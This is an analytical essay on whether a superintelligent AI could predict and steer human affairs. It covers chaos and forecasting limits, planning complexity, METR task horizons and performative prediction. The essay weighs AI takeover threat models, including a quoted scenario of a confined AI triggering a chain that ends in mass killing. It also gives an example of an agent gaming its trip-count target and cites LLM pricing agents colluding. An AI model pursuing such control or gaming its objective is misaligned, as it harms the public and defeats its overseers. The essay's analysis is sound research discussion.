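The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. This gap is hard to explain if chaos set the limit for the other participants. In the pinball formula, tripling the horizon means cubing the ratio of tolerable to initial error. If that ratio was 100 for the other participants, it would have had to be a million for the superforecasters, who would have needed to know the present state of the world 10,000 times more precisely. Most superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects. They presumably made better use of information anyone could find, which means that the other participants were well short of the limit.

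Sotala expects AI to improve on human forecasters in a similar way. People simulating events in their heads can handle only about three causes and six steps, whereas a computer can track thousands of variables and investigate many possible causes at once. A good forecast may not need many variables, however. He describes a professor who predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market economy, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. The professor's main mistake was to believe the government's claims about how ruthlessly it would close unproductive plants. Adding the government's caution as a fourth variable might have improved the forecast considerably.

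Even the best human forecasts have a short horizon. Sotala cites an estimate by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead. He also repeats an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

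AI systems have since become serious competitors to human forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute still placed superforecasters ahead of the best language models on ForecastBench, its comparison of human and AI forecasts. By late 2026, an AI system had for the first time won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting tournament, against human competitors. The win is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because luck affects who wins any one season and the cup also covers other subjects.

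A Metaculus Cup lasts only a few months and its questions have to be settled in that time, so the win is evidence about forecasts over weeks and months. Nobody can score a five-year forecast made by a 2026 system until 2031. AI may be better than humans at that range too, but there may be little that anyone can predict that far ahead.

### Acting without a long forecast

A limit on prediction restricts an agent's control only if the agent depends on long forecasts. Suppose the pinball player can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to roughly half a millimetre by the next disk, and the player can see and correct it. The player could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely while predicting only one bounce ahead. A player who can't touch the ball after launching it loses track of it after 12 bounces, even with atomic precision.

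According to AI Impacts, this kind of control requires an agent to push on the system in the same way as the disturbances do, and to make each correction before the error grows too large. People can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, for instance, but to control it they would have to adjust their actions every day. No outsider could correct for any disturbances that came from atoms inside a person's brain, but those from her surroundings, such as the news or her friends' opinions, would be easier for an agent to counter.

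But feedback requires continuing access and timely information. If a rival taxi service can win over the bus agent's passengers in two months, ridership figures that arrive every four months come too late. Feedback is also little help with a decision that nobody can reverse, such as selling the bus depot. And if people cut the agent off from a chaotic system, its influence over the details will soon fade.

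This rules out some of the more elaborate stories about AI. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in her next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that ends with factories building the means to kill everyone. No agent could predict every link in such a chain. Sotala agrees that no single plan can cover every possibility, but he thinks an AI could still adapt to new situations faster than its human opponents. In most games, experts beat novices even though they can't work out a winning strategy from the first move.

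An agent can adapt well, though, only if it has learned what works. Sotala's own review finds that people become experts where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting, but often don't where it is slow or unclear, as in intelligence analysis. He argues that an AI could still test its understanding of people against the enormous online record of social interaction, without waiting for new conversations. The AI would probably learn a lot about ordinary behaviour this way, but it would learn less about how people respond to things they have never encountered, which might include a new kind of AI agent trying to run their city.

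An agent can also avoid what it can't predict. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it carefully at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to them. They keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the board as much as possible. Sometimes an agent can also make a system less chaotic. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot fast enough can hold it upright. Traffic engineers similarly try to design roads so that traffic flows smoothly.

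Both strategies have limits. An agent that avoids chaos has to give up any goal it can reach only through chaos, such as turning one particular song into a hit without being able to promote it. Simplifying a system takes power as well as insight. For example, a bus lane would make bus journey times far more predictable by keeping buses out of the traffic, but the council has to agree to build it.

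Coarse goals, such as a target for total ridership, need only a coarse forecast. In the one-line equation from *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, the position is impossible to forecast after a minute or so, but it always stays between −2 and 2. Extra precision barely improves the forecast of that range, so a superintelligence would have little advantage in making it. But averages can also change without warning. When the pandemic arrived in 2020, years of bus ridership records became useless for forecasting within weeks. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems, the statistics shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

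Finally, humans face the same chaos and still run companies and win wars. A sceptic who claims that a superintelligence would do little better would have to show that people have already found most of the useful patterns. The superforecasters' results suggest that they haven't. AI Impacts concedes that many of the things humans predict badly don't seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

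Even a slight advantage in prediction may be enough. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* acknowledges that a machine that predicts the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading. Those five seconds help because a computer can buy and sell in far less time. They would not help the bus agent, whose proposals have to wait for the council's monthly meeting.

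## Whether long-range planning rewards greater intelligence

Suppose the council lets the bus agent make one proposal at each monthly meeting, chosen from a list of ten. Over two years, there are 10^24 possible sequences of proposals. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would take about 32 million years to get through them, and a computer ten times as fast could plan only one month further ahead in the same time.

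This count leaves out how the city responds. If ridership can change in any of five ways each month, the agent needs a policy, which is a rule that gives a proposal for every possible history of changes. A two-month policy contains six choices, one for the first month and one for the second month after each of the five possible changes, so there are 10^6 such policies. A three-month policy contains 31 choices, so there are 10^31 such policies, which is more than the number of fixed two-year sequences.

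The value of greater intelligence in planning depends on whether there are shortcuts, because it would hardly help if planning meant checking every possibility. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about when such shortcuts exist.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

The easiest case is a Markov decision process, in which the agent always sees the complete state of the world. Suppose the city can be in 1,000 possible states. The agent works out the best proposal for each state in the final month, then uses those results to do the same for the month before, and so on back to the present. This takes 24 × 1,000 × 10, or 240,000, evaluations instead of 10^24. Such a method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The number of states can still be an obstacle, since a city described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about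 10^30 possible states.

A real agent can't see the whole state. The bus agent doesn't know how many passengers are about to buy a car. A fall in ridership might call for lower fares if many of them are, or for patience if the month was just unusually wet. The agent may have to look back over its whole record to judge which is more likely. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy under partial observation is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Complexity theorists generally believe that no method is fast on all such problems, though nobody has proved it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even after unlimited preparation, an agent most likely couldn't carry out the best policy with a reasonable amount of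 memory and computing at each step.

Planning gets harder still when several agents act on separate observations, even if they all want the same thing. Suppose one agent runs a city's buses, another runs its trains, and they can't communicate. The train agent's best response to a crowded platform depends on what the bus agent would do in every situation it might be observing, so their designer has to choose both complete policies together. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that even with two agents this problem is "NEXP-hard", which means that provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The result holds even if the two agents' observations would together reveal the complete state.

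Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that when communication is free, a team with a common goal does best by sharing everything its members observe, and planning for the team is then no harder than planning for one agent. This could favour AI, because thousands of copies of one model might pool their observations far more easily than the departments of a city government can. The copies would still face the difficulty of planning for a single agent, and they would lose some of the benefit wherever they relied on people who withheld information.

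### Good plans without perfect ones

The results about partial and separate observation concern the best possible plan in the worst case. To outdo a human planner, an agent only needs a better plan than the human's in the cases that come up.

Hsu, Lee and Rong's *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* examines a problem called Tag, in which a robot hunts a moving target on a grid of 29 cells. The robot knows its own position but sees the target only when they are in the same cell. Tag has 870 states, so the robot's belief about the current state is a list of 870 probabilities. When researchers introduced Tag, it was among the largest problems of its kind anyone had attempted. Two years later, an algorithm found an approximate solution in less than a minute, and a later one by Hsu and colleagues took less than five seconds.

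Their explanation is that the problem is easier than its number of states suggests. The robot always knows where it is, so it is uncertain only about which of the 29 cells the target is in. Hsu and colleagues proved that an agent can plan efficiently if a fairly small set of sample beliefs includes one close to every belief the agent could reach.

Planning is harder when the agent could end up with a huge variety of beliefs, but the best policy would lead it through only a few. Finding even a good approximation is then NP-hard, which again probably means that no method is always fast. But if someone supplies sample beliefs that cover the situations the best policy leads to, the agent can find a good policy quickly. Intelligence or experience could therefore make a large difference here. For example, a transport planner who knows that strikes and school holidays matter, and that most other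 events don't, has a much smaller problem to solve.

Better observation also makes planning easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) assumes that every observation is at least somewhat informative, as with a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. New observations then correct a mistaken belief exponentially fast, so the agent can plan almost as well using only its recent history. This reduces the planning time from exponential to quasi-polynomial, where the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical exponential formula, 2^n, gives about 10^301 steps, while a typical quasi-polynomial one, n^(log2 n), gives about 10^30, which is still far too many to carry out.

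Golowich and colleagues point out that planners can often add better sensors even when they can't change how a system behaves. A good monthly survey might help the bus agent more than a faster computer would.

Teams that can't communicate freely have fewer ways to make planning easier. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) shows that some limits on coordination remain even when the agents accept approximate solutions. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify easier classes of team problem. But Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, found that some simplifications of this kind depend on the agents being largely independent of each other, and that relaxing this condition very slightly brings back the full difficulty.

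These planning methods also start from a complete description of how the world works, which nobody has for a city. The hardness results rule out a general way for humans or AI to find perfect plans quickly, but they don't show how much better an AI's plans could be than a human's.

### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

In 2022, Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argued that AI would have little advantage at long-range planning. They accept that AI may come to perform far better than any human in many fields, and that someone might build an AI that makes plans lasting years. They doubt that such an AI would plan much better than people who have AI tools of their own. Their argument has five steps:

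1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the more uncertainty there is that no skill can remove. Societies are chaotic, at least in a loose sense, so even the most sophisticated forecast has a prediction horizon.
2. An advantage in processing information therefore shrinks as the horizon gets longer.
3. Some work is short-term, in the sense that others can judge the product on its own merits. They can test a piece of software or check the design of a bridge before anyone uses it. Nobody can judge a company's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.
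4. Greater intelligence will therefore improve engineering more than strategy, and an AI engineer will be more useful than an AI chief executive.
5. Humans will have short-term AI too. A long-term AI would have to outcompete people who already have AI engineers, advisers and security tools.

Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase market share. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that could be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen. They think such strategies are much less useful in an unpredictable world, and that sensible boards wouldn't follow them blindly.

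The first two steps are well supported as claims about forecasts, but a firm can do well without a long forecast, just as the pinball player can by correcting the ball after every bounce. Suppose the AI firm makes slightly better decisions about each coming quarter, so it grows by 3% a quarter while its rival grows by 2%. If they start at the same size, the AI firm will be 48% larger after ten years, even though it never planned more than three months ahead.

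Barak and Edelman could reply that the human chief executive would get equally good short-term advice from her own AI. Their argument then depends on the fifth step, which holds only if keeping a human in charge puts the firm at little disadvantage. Their own footnote on chess gives reason to doubt this. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since the release of AlphaZero, a much stronger program trained by reinforcement learning, presumably because the human would add nothing. Unlike chess, running a company has no fixed rules or agreed final score, so human judgement may remain useful there for longer.

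One reader objected that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works, so the essay would have to show that every such strategy fails. That standard is too high for an essay that claims only to be more likely right than wrong. But the objection identifies a gap in the argument, because even if greater intelligence usually helps little, an agent that can choose its opportunities may find an exception.

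### What test scores say about leaders

Barak and Edelman also use evidence about human leaders. They take data from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which reports average cognitive scores from the army's entrance tests for Swedish men in different occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the national average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
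| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher on intelligence tests than the heads of large firms, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman expect that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population in intelligence, about three standard deviations above average.

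In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues found a similar pattern in pay. Among 59,000 Swedish men, average cognitive test scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the national average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

These figures show who gets the top jobs, not how much intelligence helps people do them. Medical schools select for academic ability, while parties and voters also look for loyalty, charm and local connections. Doctors would therefore score higher than mayors even if intelligence were equally useful in both jobs. A better test would compare the results of more and less intelligent leaders in similar posts. The table's one hint that intelligence matters is that the average score rises with the size of the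 firm, but larger firms may just have more applicants to choose from.

Barak and Edelman anticipate this objection, arguing that if smarter chief executives did much better, companies that pay so much for leaders would already be hiring them. But this assumes that boards can tell which leaders are good. Barak and Edelman themselves say that evaluating chief executives is controversial, citing Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, whose success is disputed even in hindsight.

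Companies may also be unable to find everything they want in one person. Suppose a job requires someone in the top 1% for each of three unrelated traits, such as stamina, charm and knowledge of the industry. Only one person in a million qualifies, or about ten people in a country the size of Sweden. The chance that any of the ten is also in the top 0.1% for intelligence is only about 1%. The company would have to settle for someone less intelligent, however useful intelligence was in the job. The designers of an AI might not face this trade-off.

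The range of human scores is also too narrow to support strong conclusions about superintelligence. The gap between mayors and doctors is only 0.6 of a standard deviation. The test's scale stops at 9, two standard deviations above average, so no occupation could average as high as Barak and Edelman say they would expect of leaders. The scores provide no evidence about the effects of thinking a thousand times faster or running as thousands of copies. These data can't show whether the benefits of intelligence level off above the human range.

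Another reader questioned whether leaders have longer horizons than scientists and engineers. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many companies, by contrast, concentrate on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. If leaders don't have longer horizons, the modest scores of politicians and executives are weak evidence of how much intelligence helps with long-range planning.

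### Which premises AI progress has overtaken

Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had so far had "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings, and gave a reason to expect continuing difficulty. If an agent receives a reward only at the end of a task, and every step might lead to a dead end, its chance of learning anything useful falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, only 0.6% of 100-step attempts reach the end.

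But by the same formula, a more reliable agent, with a 0.5% chance of a dead end, succeeds in 61% of attempts. Language models begin reinforcement learning with much of this reliability, because they have already learned from human writing how people do many kinds of work. Since 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, AI companies have used reinforcement learning to make language models much better at mathematics and programming. The premise of limited success is therefore out of date. So is the essay's picture of a powerful AI trained mainly on short-term objectives such as predicting the next word, since companies now also reward models for completing whole tasks.

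The claim that uncertainty grows with the planning horizon is unaffected. Much of the progress has also come on tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, which Barak and Edelman would class as short-term work. An AI company can have a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass the tests, but it can't run a city for ten years, score the result and start again from the same position.

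### How long a task AI agents can complete

The best-known measure of progress on longer tasks is the task time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each agent would succeed half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

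Progress has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, the longest of which takes a person about 30 hours.

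A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human 16 hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the figure does not measure how long an agent can work alone. An agent with this horizon may still be unreliable. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) emphasises the wide gap between horizons at 50% and 80% success. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it would complete a 64-hour task only 6% of the time and would have almost no chance of completing a two-year project.

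An agent that can repair its mistakes will do better than this calculation suggests. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons partly to agents adapting better to mistakes, along with better reliability, reasoning and tool use. Whether an agent fails also depends on the kind of task as well as its length. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

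The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) have also questioned what a longer horizon means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. For most of the range, tasks that took people longer were also harder for AI, but tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in time horizons, but they see no reason to assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than those in the dataset.

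A simple extrapolation shows how much depends on that assumption. Two years of full-time work is about 4,000 hours, or eight doublings from 16 hours. At 3.5 months per doubling, agents would reach a two-year horizon in a little over two years. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated more cautiously, saying that if their results generalised to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

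Even if an AI agent had a two-year time horizon on software tasks, that would be little evidence about whether it could steer a city for two years. METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. According to METR, agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. Nguyen and Fithian also cite studies, one on understanding videos and another on a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which the time a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI would succeed at it.

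METR's method would be very hard to extend to the bus agent's job. METR usually has several people attempt each task and runs each AI six times from the same starting point. Testing the bus agent this way would require several identical cities, two years for each attempt, and a way to tell how much of each result was due to luck.

METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system. Each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The bus agent would need the same persistence, but would also have to deal with shopkeepers and taxi firms who change their behaviour once they learn its plan.

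## How people and institutions respond to being steered

If an AI agent running a bus service plans to cut fares, a taxi firm that hears about it can lower its own prices before the cut takes effect. Publishing a forecast can similarly give people a reason to change their plans. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

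### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose an app forecasts the traffic on a bridge, in cars a minute, and some drivers who expect a jam take another route. Traffic follows this rule:

traffic = 100 − 0.5 × forecast

If the app forecasts 100 cars a minute, only 50 turn up. Its designers refit it to the new data, so it forecasts 50, and 75 turn up. They refit it again, so it forecasts 75, and 62.5 turn up. After a few more rounds, both the forecast and the traffic settle near 66.7 cars a minute.

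If drivers react more strongly, so that the coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.5, a forecast of 50 brings 40 cars, a forecast of 40 brings 52, and a forecast of 52 brings 37.6. The errors grow with every round, and refitting never finds the one forecast that would come true. An agent that models the drivers' response can find it by solving forecast = 100 − 1.2 × forecast, which gives 45.5. If the response is a straight line, the agent can work out the coefficient from the results of any two different forecasts.

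A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts because people respond to it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated refitting settles down. They call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that appear once people have responded to it, so that refitting leaves it unchanged. Refitting always converges to a single stable model if:

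ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the population, or how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards on either side of the best fit.
- β measures how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of that error curve, and so move the best fit.

If the designers measure error by squaring it, γ equals β, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the bridge example, ε is the size of the drivers' response. At 0.5, each refit halves the distance to the stable forecast, while at 1.2, each refit increases it by a fifth. The condition limits designers who only refit, but a more intelligent agent can often avoid this limit by modelling the response.

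Modelling how people respond to a forecast can't help if no forecast would come true once published. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a later survey, *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any unbroken line across the square from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal where the forecast and the outcome are equal.

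A sudden jump in the response removes this guarantee. Suppose, to adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues, that an app gives the probability that a beach car park will be full. If it gives 50% or more, everyone stays away and the car park is empty. If it gives less, everyone comes and fills it, so the forecast is wrong either way. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that jumps are common because people often act when a prediction passes a threshold, as when doctors treat every patient above a certain level of risk. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

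An agent may care more about changing what people do than about predicting it correctly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the world as it is, from steering, which means using predictions to push people towards a different pattern. Steering can work well. *Performative Power* (2022) uses data from an observational study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. About 233 of every 10,000 people shown an advert in the second slot clicked on it. Moving the advert to the first slot added about 48 clicks, an increase of 21%, though most people still didn't click. The search engine needed only control over the order of the page, not insight into any individual.

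### Patterns that disappear when someone uses them

If the coefficient were 0.5, a road agency could hold traffic on the bridge to 30 cars a minute by forecasting 140. But drivers who kept finding far less traffic than forecast would soon ignore the forecasts, and the rule connecting forecast to traffic would no longer hold. The basic model of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover this, because in it the same forecast always produces the same response.

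The economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to economic policy models in 1976. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the patterns that economists measured under the old one. For example, past data seemed to show that a country could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. But if a government keeps inflation high to exploit this, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the benefit disappears.

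Lucas also argued that the qualities that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its ability to evaluate a new policy. An AI system that wins forecasting tournaments may therefore be poor at predicting what would happen if it ran a bus system. Economists responded by trying to model people's underlying goals and expectations, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed. A very capable agent could do the same, perhaps much better.

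*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya. The researchers built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones, much as some lenders do to decide who gets a loan. They first paid people to change particular habits, to learn how hard each habit was to fake. Outgoing texts were easy to change, incoming calls were harder, and the variation in call length was harder to change than the average. They then offered people money if the app classified them as, for example, high earners.

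When the researchers told people how the algorithm worked, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. A model that gave less weight to easily faked habits lost only about 8%. Anticipating people's responses therefore prevented about two-thirds of the loss, which is good evidence that such responses can sometimes be modelled. But the stakes were small, and the app's users were acting as individuals rather than as an organised opposition. The researchers also needed experiments to learn what people could fake, and an agent running a city might have to run similar ones.

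A measure tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to look poorer. Responses like this damage an agent's observations as well as its plans, since it may be unable to tell a poor household from one that did not report its television.

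A measure can also fail without anyone reacting to it. If the bus agent's target is the number of trips, it can split a popular route in two so that each journey across the split counts as two trips. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that any objective developers give an AI will differ somewhat from what they want, and that nobody can know in advance at what point optimising it further becomes harmful. This mainly limits what developers can get from an agent, because splitting the route fully achieves the agent's goal if that goal is only to record more trips.

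### Opponents who can toss a coin

Some people gain directly by making an agent's predictions fail. In the game of matching pennies, for example, an agent and its opponent each secretly choose heads or tails. The agent wins if the choices match, and the opponent wins if they differ.

If the opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent wins half the time whatever it does. If it plays heads with probability p, its chance of winning is p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½. The opponent therefore needs no skill to hold even a superintelligent agent to a draw on average, provided the agent can't see or tamper with the coin.

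The minimax value of this game for the agent is one half. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the minimax value is the most a player can guarantee on average against any opponent, and also the most they can average against an opponent who plays perfectly. Greater intelligence can't raise this value, but an agent can exceed it when its opponent makes mistakes. People are generally bad at acting randomly and tend to switch too often between heads and tails. Against someone who switches 60% of the time, an agent that always bets on a switch wins 60% of the rounds after the first.

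People come closer to perfect play when it is easier. Anyone can play matching pennies perfectly by flipping a coin, which is mostly why the game is fair. Chess also has a minimax value, the result each side can guarantee with perfect play, but no human plays well enough to enforce it, so Stockfish beats everyone. A person negotiating a contract or fighting a takeover has no defence as simple as flipping a coin, and a smarter opponent would probably find many mistakes to exploit.

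Resources can also change the value itself. Suppose fare dodgers can enter through any of ten stations and the bus company's agent has one inspector. If the dodgers choose stations at random, the inspector catches 10% of them, however cleverly the agent assigns her. Five inspectors at different stations would catch 50%, and ten would catch everyone. If 30% of the dodgers use the main station out of habit, the agent can catch 30% by placing a single inspector there, at least until the dodgers notice and switch stations.

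### Working out where everyone will end up

A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if no participant would gain by being the only one to change. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Computers can find an equilibrium quickly in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but most social situations involve more people and some shared interests. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2009 that finding an equilibrium in general games is PPAD-complete. Problems of this kind always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and computer scientists suspect that no such method exists.

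Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that this difficulty also applies to forecasts. When people's responses are even slightly too strong to guarantee that refitting converges, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game. This holds even when designers use squared error and responses are linear. The bridge forecast was easy because it involved one number. On a large road network, the traffic on each road can depend on the forecasts for many others, and every forecast must stay between zero and the road's capacity.

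Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random between several models. A stable mixture always exists, however abruptly people respond, and their algorithm finds one efficiently for standard measures of error. But a stable mixture need not be accurate. The beach car park app, for example, could alternate at random between forecasts of 50% and just under 50%, leaving the car park empty half the time and full half the time. This mixture would be stable because no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on the same days, but it would be useless to drivers.

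The forecaster also has to release models to see how people respond. Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With the method in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), the number of releases needed grows as a power of the desired precision. With Farina and Perdomo's new algorithm, it is proportional to the logarithm of the precision times the number of adjustable parameters in the model. For a model with ten parameters, ignoring constant factors, each tenfold gain in precision takes about 23 more releases, or almost two years at one a month.

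Farina and Perdomo proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when high precision is needed. This limit applies to any agent that starts out knowing nothing about how people will respond, however fast it thinks. An agent with a good theory of how drivers respond might need far fewer releases.

The results on computing equilibria are weaker evidence that an agent can't control outcomes. Like the results on planning, they concern the worst case, and the agent's opponents face the same difficulty. If no computer can find the equilibrium of a large market, the traders in it won't have calculated it either. To make money, an agent needs to predict what those traders will do, which may be much easier than finding the equilibrium.

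### The case against solipsistic AI

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to the way companies build AI. The paper calls an AI solipsistic if its designers train and test it as though the world would not react to it. Unlike a benchmark, customers, regulators and rival AI systems change in response to an AI as it improves. This position paper includes some formal definitions and one mathematical proposition, but its broadest claims go well beyond the mathematics.

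The formal part starts with a Markov decision process, in which fixed rules give the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Once others adapt to the agent's policy, π, as the taxi firm does, this probability also depends on π and becomes P_π(s′|s,a). The agent is then in a Markov game, which has several players and no single best policy, because each player's best policy depends on what the others do.

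Trivedi and colleagues define a policy as self-undermining when changes that improve its results on past data make its results worse in use. Their proposition splits the effect of such a change into two parts:

change in results = gain if nobody adapts + effect of others adapting

Suppose an AI agent that sets bus fares finds from past data that evening passengers rarely compare prices, so it raises their fare by 10p. This would earn the company an extra £10,000 a week if passengers behaved as before. But if the rise leads enough of them to discover and switch to a cheaper taxi service, costing the company £15,000 a week, the company loses £5,000 a week overall. If the lost custom costs only £4,000 a week, the company still gains £6,000.

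By the proposition, a policy is self-undermining if others respond in their own best interests and their responses change smoothly with the policy, harm the agent, and are large enough. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, and Trivedi and colleagues only sketch a proof. The proposition shows that self-undermining can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. They also claim that the effect will be stronger for more capable systems, because exploiting a pattern more deeply gives others a stronger incentive to adapt. This claim is plausible, but the proposition doesn't prove it.

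In the paper's own example of algorithmic pricing, sellers benefit from each other's responses, contrary to the assumption that others' responses harm the agent. The paper cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and later work by Fish and colleagues in which agents based on language models did the same. The algorithms' adaptation to each other helped the sellers because a firm can charge more when its rivals do, while customers pay more. These experiments used artificial markets, and in real ones customers, new competitors or regulators might eventually bring prices down.

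People's responses can also keep a change in place. Trivedi and colleagues stress that many social situations have several equilibria and that a powerful AI could tip a society into a worse one that is hard to leave. Suppose few people take the bus because it runs once an hour, and it runs once an hour because few people take it. If an agent pays for a bus every ten minutes for a year, enough people may sell their cars and start riding that the frequent service continues after the agent stops paying.

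### Can an agent predict the responses to itself?

A more capable AI could try to model everyone's adaptations in advance. Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to think this would fail:

- Novelty: no past data can show how people will behave once a new kind of AI operates among them at scale.
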